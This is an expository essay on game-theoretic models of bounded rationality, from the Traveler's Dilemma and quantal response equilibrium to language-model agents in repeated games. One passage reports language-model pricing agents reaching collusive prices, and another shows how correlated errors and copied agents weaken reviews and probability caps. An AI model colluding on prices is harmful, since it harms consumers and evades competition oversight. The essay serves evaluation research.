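The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994. An airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller to name a value without consulting the other. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, it pays both the lower claim, adding a bonus for the traveller who claimed less and deducting an equal penalty from the one who claimed more. Goeree and Holt had students play a version of the game once, with claims from 180 to 300 cents and a penalty of either 5 or 180 cents.

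Suppose both players plan to claim 300. With a penalty of 5, a player who switches to 299 receives 299 + 5 = 304, a gain of 4. With a penalty of 180, the same switch yields 299 + 180 = 479, a gain of 179. Undercutting by 1 raises a player's payoff at every common claim above 180, so the only Nash equilibrium under either penalty is for both to claim 180.

Satisficing by rank distinguishes the two games. If the other agent claims 300 and the penalty is 5, only claims from 296 to 299 earn more than a claim of 300, so 300 ranks fifth. When the penalty is 180, every lower claim earns more, so 300 ranks last of the 121 possible claims.

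| Model | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 180 | 180 |
| Epsilon-equilibrium without randomness, epsilon = 4 | Any common claim | 180 |
| Satisficing equilibrium, k = 5 | Any common claim, and some unequal low ones | Nothing above 188 |
| Level-1 player | 290 or 291 | 180 |
| QRE, lambda = 0.12 per cent | Average of about 283 | Almost always 180 |
| Students' average | 280 | 201 |

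Nash equilibrium is the only model in the table that doesn't predict the effect of the penalty. Epsilon-equilibrium and satisficing equilibrium explain why high claims can persist when the penalty is small, but they also allow both players to claim 180 or 240. Pradelski and Tarbush find the same result in a smaller version of the game, with claims from $2 to $11 and a $2 penalty. Every pair of equal claims in that version is an equilibrium in top-two actions, so predicting the high claims people make would also require a theory of how players settle on one equilibrium.

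QRE predicts the students' average claim in the 5-cent game well, even though its lambda comes from a different experiment. But it gets the individual claims wrong, predicting that about 3% of players will claim exactly 300, when roughly 80% of the students did. No other lambda would fix this, because a claim of 299 never earns less than a claim of 300 and sometimes earns more, so softmax always makes 299 the more likely of the two. Many students may have claimed 300 because it was the obvious way to cooperate, or because they didn't think a few cents were worth pursuing.

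### How errors compound

The reason QRE predicts high claims is that scattered claims weaken the incentive to undercut. Claiming one cent more has two effects. It earns an extra cent if the other player's claim is higher, but it risks losing the bonus or incurring the penalty:

gain from claiming one cent more = P(other claims more) − penalty × (P(other claims this amount) + P(other claims one cent more))

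If the other player always claims 300, moving from 299 to 300 changes the payoff by 1 − 5 = −4 cents. But if the other player's claims are spread evenly over all 121 values, the 5-cent loss becomes an expected loss of only 2 × 5 ÷ 121, or 0.08 cents. Raising the claim pays until the chance that the other player has claimed more falls to 8%, which happens at about 290. With a penalty of 180, the expected loss is almost 3 cents, so raising the claim never pays.

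Holt, in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, shows how this builds up step by step. In his spreadsheet, players choose among 13 claims from 80 to 200 cents in steps of 10, with a penalty of 10 and a lambda of 0.1 per cent:

1. Suppose a player is certain that the other will claim 80. Claiming 80 earns 80, and any higher claim earns 70.
2. The softmax formula gives 80 a probability of 18% and each higher claim about 7%. There are twelve higher claims, so the average is already 133.
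3. A player who expects that pattern has good reason to claim more, and the next average is 166.
4. After two more rounds the average settles at 178, where the expected and predicted choices match. This is a QRE.

An error that loses only 10 cents has moved the outcome almost to the other end of the range. Compounding can also work in the opposite direction. In the same spreadsheet, the outcome returns to 80 if the penalty is 50, or if the penalty stays at 10 but lambda rises to 1.

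Capra, Holt and colleagues tested these predictions in 1999. Students played ten rounds with changing partners, making claims between 80 and 200 cents. With penalties of 5 and 10 cents, average claims started about a dollar above the Nash equilibrium and rose slightly. With a penalty of 80 cents, they started at about 120 cents and came close to 80 in the last four rounds. The lambda fitted to all the data was about 0.12, with payoffs measured in cents.

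A stronger test is whether that lambda also predicts behavior in a different game. Goeree and colleagues describe a later experiment in which two firms set prices between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sold one unit. The other had to match that price and sold 0.8 or 0.2 units, depending on the version. A firm can always earn more by slightly undercutting its rival, so the Nash price is 60 in both versions.

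| Units sold by the dearer firm | Nash equilibrium | Level-1 player | QRE, lambda from the Traveler's Dilemma | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 133 | 128 | 121 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 90 | 78 | 69 |

Without refitting, QRE predicted prices more accurately than level-1 in both versions, although its predictions were somewhat too high. In the more competitive version, the Nash prediction was about as accurate as QRE's. The level-1 predictions were close to the first-round prices but did not predict the later fall in the more competitive version. This suggests using level-k for agents that meet once and QRE for agents that have had time to learn about each other.

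There is also evidence against the compounding explanation. If compounding fully explained players' claims, a player's claim should depend on the other player's penalty, because that penalty affects what the other player will claim. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed the two players' penalties separately. Changing a player's own penalty accounted for the entire effect of changing both. But the other player's penalty mattered when a player's own penalty was low, so people anticipated each other to some extent. In *Anchors of Strategic Reasoning in the Traveler's Dilemma*, a chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), people played many versions of the game without learning the results, and they differed in how far ahead they reasoned.

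An agent that plays the Nash equilibrium can do badly against imperfect opponents. In one of Holt's classes, a team faced claims of 195, 117, 117 and 100 in the first four rounds, with a penalty of 10. Making the equilibrium claim of 80 in every round would have earned 360 cents, while claiming 200 would have earned 489. Holt also reports that a Nobel-winning economist played an online version against law students' recorded claims, which averaged about 180. The economist claimed around 130 each time and earned about 25% less than a law student had against the same opponents. An evaluator who scores agents by their closeness to equilibrium would have ranked the economist above the student.

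### Ranks, losses and fragile equilibria

Epsilon-equilibrium and satisficing equilibrium make mostly the same predictions in the Traveler's Dilemma. Their predictions differ in the 11–20 game, where each player receives the amount they request, plus 20 shekels if they request exactly one shekel less than the other player.

If both players request 20, either could have earned 39 by requesting 19 instead. No other request would have earned more than 20, so 20 is the second-best response. With a k of 2, the satisficing equilibria are therefore both players requesting 20, or one requesting 20 and the other 19. With a k of 4, they include every pair of requests from 17 to 20 except both players requesting 17.

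Epsilon-equilibrium rules this outcome out unless epsilon is at least 19, because each player gave up 19 shekels by requesting 20. If players don't randomise, the first equilibrium appears at an epsilon of 8, when one player requests 11 and the other 12. The player who requests 11 gets the bonus. The other cannot undercut 11, so their best option is to request 20, which would earn only 8 more. All these equilibria consist of similarly low requests until epsilon reaches 18. People in the original experiment mostly made high requests, as satisficing predicts. QRE and the random Nash equilibrium also fit the data reasonably well, so this game is evidence against epsilon-equilibrium but does not favour satisficing over QRE.

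Pradelski and Tarbush designed another game, Double or Dozen, to distinguish satisficing from QRE. Two brothers each write down a number of dreidels (spinning tops) from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, each gets his own number, and the one who wrote the smaller number gets an extra 12. If the numbers match, each gets double his number.

If both brothers write 10, each gets 20, but either could get 21 by switching to 9 alone. Both writing 10 is the only satisficing equilibrium with k = 2, and it is an epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon of at least 1. QRE predicts lower numbers or a wide spread, because writing 10 is safe only if the other brother almost certainly does the same. If the other writes 9, a brother who writes 10 gets 10, whereas writing 8 would have earned him 20.

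Suppose each brother has a lambda of 1 per dreidel and first expects the other to write 10. His most likely response is then 9, with a probability of 51%. If he expects the other to respond that way, his own most likely response falls to 7. A loss of one dreidel therefore starts a decline that neither an epsilon of 1 nor a k of 2 would predict. Pradelski and Tarbush report no experiment with this game, so we know where the models' predictions differ but not which model is right. The game would be easy to run on language models, and because it is recent, they are less likely to have seen solutions in training.

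The Halving game is a proposed third game, meant to separate satisficing from level-k. Players request 1 to 10 marbles and normally get what they request. But a player who requests half of the other's request, rounded down, gets 11 and leaves the other with nothing. The only satisficing equilibrium with a k of 2 is for both players to request 10. Players at level 2 or above request 5 or less, whatever they assume about level 0.

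### Quantilizers in games

There seems to be no published theory of how quantilizers behave against one another, so the calculation here is only an illustration. It uses the Traveler's Dilemma with a penalty of 5, and both players are quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Each samples evenly from the claims that earn the most against the other's actual play.

| Each player samples from | Both choosing the lowest claims | Both choosing the highest claims |
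|---|---|---|
| The best 18 claims (q = 0.149) | Equilibrium, average 188.5 | Not an equilibrium |
| The best 21 claims (q = 0.174) | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium, average 290 |

With 18 claims to choose from, the players cannot keep choosing the highest ones. If both chose from 283 to 300, a claim of 282 would earn 287, slightly more than the 286.8 that a claim of 300 earns. Each player would therefore replace 300 with 282, and the range would begin to move down. With 21 claims, the players can stay in the range from 280 to 300, because a claim of 279 earns 284, less than the 285.2 that a claim of 300 earns. Changing q by 2.5 percentage points can therefore move the average claim by about 100 cents, whereas it would barely affect the agent's score on a fixed menu.

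The quantilizer's cap on probabilities still holds for each agent, but it is weaker for outcomes that require two agents. Suppose a harm occurs only if both agents take an action with a base probability of 1 in 1,000. With q at 0.1, each agent takes it at most 1% of the time. If the agents choose independently, both take it in at most 1 in 10,000 games, which is 100 times the base rate of one in a million. If they are copies that always make the same choice, both could take it in 1% of games.

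### Diplomacy and pricing agents

Before language models, the best-known use of an error model in a multiplayer game was in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. An agent trained only against copies of itself can become very good against them and still misjudge people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalized their agents for departing from a model of human play.

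The penalty leads to softmax choice with human play as the base distribution. Suppose people support an ally 90% of the time and otherwise betray it, and betrayal is worth 2 points more. With a lambda of 0.5, the agent supports the ally 77% of the time. With a uniform base distribution, it would do so only 27% of the time. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people and no negotiation, two of these agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. This result shows that the rule is a good way to design an agent for play with people, but it doesn't show that people choose by softmax.

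In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices for competing firms. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. The high prices could come from compounding errors, as in quantal response equilibrium, or from firms accepting slightly less profit than their best response would earn to keep a cartel going, as in Radner's epsilon-equilibria. An evaluator could test for a cartel by forcing one agent to cut its price for a single round. If the agents sustain high prices through retaliation, the others should cut their prices too and later return to the old price.

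### Scoring predictions for language models

In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) compared QRE with a new model on 201,600 choices by six versions of GPT-5. They collected the choices in twelve games with two actions per player, for which human data already existed.

CQRE starts from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Like epsilon-equilibrium, CQRE relaxes this condition by letting players gain up to a fixed amount by disobeying. It predicts the most evenly spread pattern of joint play that meets the relaxed condition. It therefore gives a definite probability for every outcome, which epsilon-equilibrium does not, and it allows the players' actions to be correlated.

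Zhao and colleagues fitted both models and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between predicted and observed play, where zero is a perfect fit:

| Players | Cases | QRE | CQRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Two language models | 432 | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| A person and a language model | 144 | 0.089 | 0.100 |

How well the theories fit depends much more on whether people or language models are playing than on which of the two theories is used. When people play, QRE gives the observed outcomes, on average, 99% of the probability that a perfect description would give them, but only 78% when language models play. Part of this gap may exist because the human data average over many people, which smooths out extreme choices, while each language-model case involves one particular pair.

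CQRE's advantage is also less clear because Zhao and colleagues measured fit on the same data they used for fitting, and CQRE has more parameters. It has a separate allowance for each player and action, which makes four parameters in a game with two actions per player, compared with one for QRE. A version with a single allowance, which is a fairer comparison, still fit the human data better than QRE, at 0.007, but by a smaller margin. Zhao and colleagues built the mixed cases by multiplying the separate frequencies of people and language models. This makes the two players independent by construction, as QRE assumes, so these cases can't be used to test for correlation.

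The comparison also covered games with more actions and more players. In seven two-player games with three to seven actions, CQRE fitted significantly better for 111 of 147 pairs of language models and QRE for 24. In a three-player game, CQRE fitted better for all 56 combinations. QRE did better in some games where the language models almost always played the Nash equilibrium, because QRE with a high lambda can predict near-certain choices, while CQRE tends to spread probability across actions.

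### Repeated games between language models

A QRE fitted to single rounds leaves out how players respond to earlier moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun, for instance, treated every round as a separate game when they fitted lambda. Such a model would poorly describe the agents in the contracting experiments, because those agents usually retaliated.

The amount of history a language model sees can change how it plays. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested language models in a repeated Traveler's Dilemma while varying how many past rounds they could see. Llama-3.3-70B had an average reward of 5.00 in 17 of 18 conditions. Another model's average ranged from about 2 to 5 depending on history length. A lambda fitted to the second model at one history length might therefore predict its play poorly at another. Llama's results raise a different problem, because play that hardly ever varies gives little evidence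 of how an agent makes mistakes.

Changing the stakes can help distinguish the models of bounded rationality. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 10, 6, 2 and 0, or those numbers multiplied by 0.1 or 10. For a single round, QRE with a lambda of 0.36 predicts cooperation rates of 47% at the lowest stakes, 28% at the middle stakes and 0.1% at the highest. Satisficing by rank predicts no change, because the order of the payoffs stays the same.

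Huynh and colleagues found that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs, and that the language models moved towards defection near the end of the game. Both results count against a model based on payoff ranks alone. But the language of the prompt, English or Vietnamese, sometimes mattered as much as which language model was playing. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise familiar strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, rather than fitting QRE.

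The Traveler's Dilemma may be a better test because it offers more actions and its penalty can vary without rescaling the rest of the game. *Coopshift* (2026) gives language models versions with 8 to 64 possible claims, starting at 2, and four penalty sizes. With 64 claims, the penalty ranges from about 2.6 to 13.6. A level-1 player would claim 60 at the lowest penalty and 38 at the highest, while the Nash equilibrium is always 2. An evaluator could fit each bounded-rationality model at one penalty and score its predictions at the other three.

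### Mistakes that agents share

QRE assumes that the players' errors are independent. This is plausible for two strangers in a laboratory but less so for two agents built on the same language model or on models trained on similar text.

Whether agents do better with independent or shared errors depends on the task. Suppose two agents must save their work in the same file format, and each wrongly picks the older format 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the formats clash 32% of the time. If they always err together, the formats never clash. Now suppose the second agent reviews the first one's work, and each misses 20% of problems. Together they miss 4% of problems if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones.

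Most of the evidence for shared errors comes from tests with one right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options. If two models guessed at random and were both wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. Actual agreement was substantially higher, reaching 97% for two related Llama models. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. As agents improve and make fewer mistakes, they may therefore share a larger proportion of them.

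Adding more models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Some of this agreement may arise only because a question has one very tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models share a wrong answer with the rate expected from their error rates and other models' answers to the same question. This correction helps explain why two models fail together, but an evaluator who wants to know how often they will do so needs the uncorrected figure.

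In a market, shared errors keep individual mistakes from averaging out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, while between people it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose 100 trading agents each estimate a price with a standard error of $10. If their errors are independent, the average estimate has a standard error of $1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, it is $8.80, so the market price could be almost as wrong as a single agent's estimate.

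To detect shared errors, an evaluator has to keep the agents' choices paired by prompt. Two agents may each pick the wrong action in 20% of runs, and their separate totals will be the same whether they fail on the same prompts or on different ones. Fitting QRE to those totals would reproduce each agent's error rate but give the wrong probability that both fail at once.

### Agents that know they are similar

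Shared reasoning can also change an agent's choice if the agent knows about it. In most game theory, a player who considers switching actions assumes that the others will not change theirs. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) replaces this assumption with a similarity score, b, the probability that the other player makes the same switch. At b = 0 the resulting equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players choose whatever is best for both when they act alike.

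In the Traveler's Dilemma with a penalty of 5, a player who considers moving from 300 to 299 expects

b × 299 + (1 − b) × 304 = 304 − 5b

This is no better than 300 once b reaches 0.8, so both players claiming 300 is an equilibrium. With a penalty of 180, b would have to be at least 0.994. Like QRE, this model predicts high claims only when the penalty is small, but it doesn't require players to make mistakes.

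Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score from 0% to 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 7 of 10 runs, and not at all at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

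As the score rose, the models' written reasoning increasingly included the argument that the other player would probably reach the same decision, and the stated aim was still to maximize the model's own payoff. This suggests that the cooperation was not noise, but an evaluator who fitted QRE to these choices without knowing about the score would conclude that it was.

The similarity score had this effect even when it was inaccurate. Cooperation hardly changed with the benchmark used to calculate the score, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. A false score could therefore lead an agent to cooperate with an opponent that has already decided to defect.
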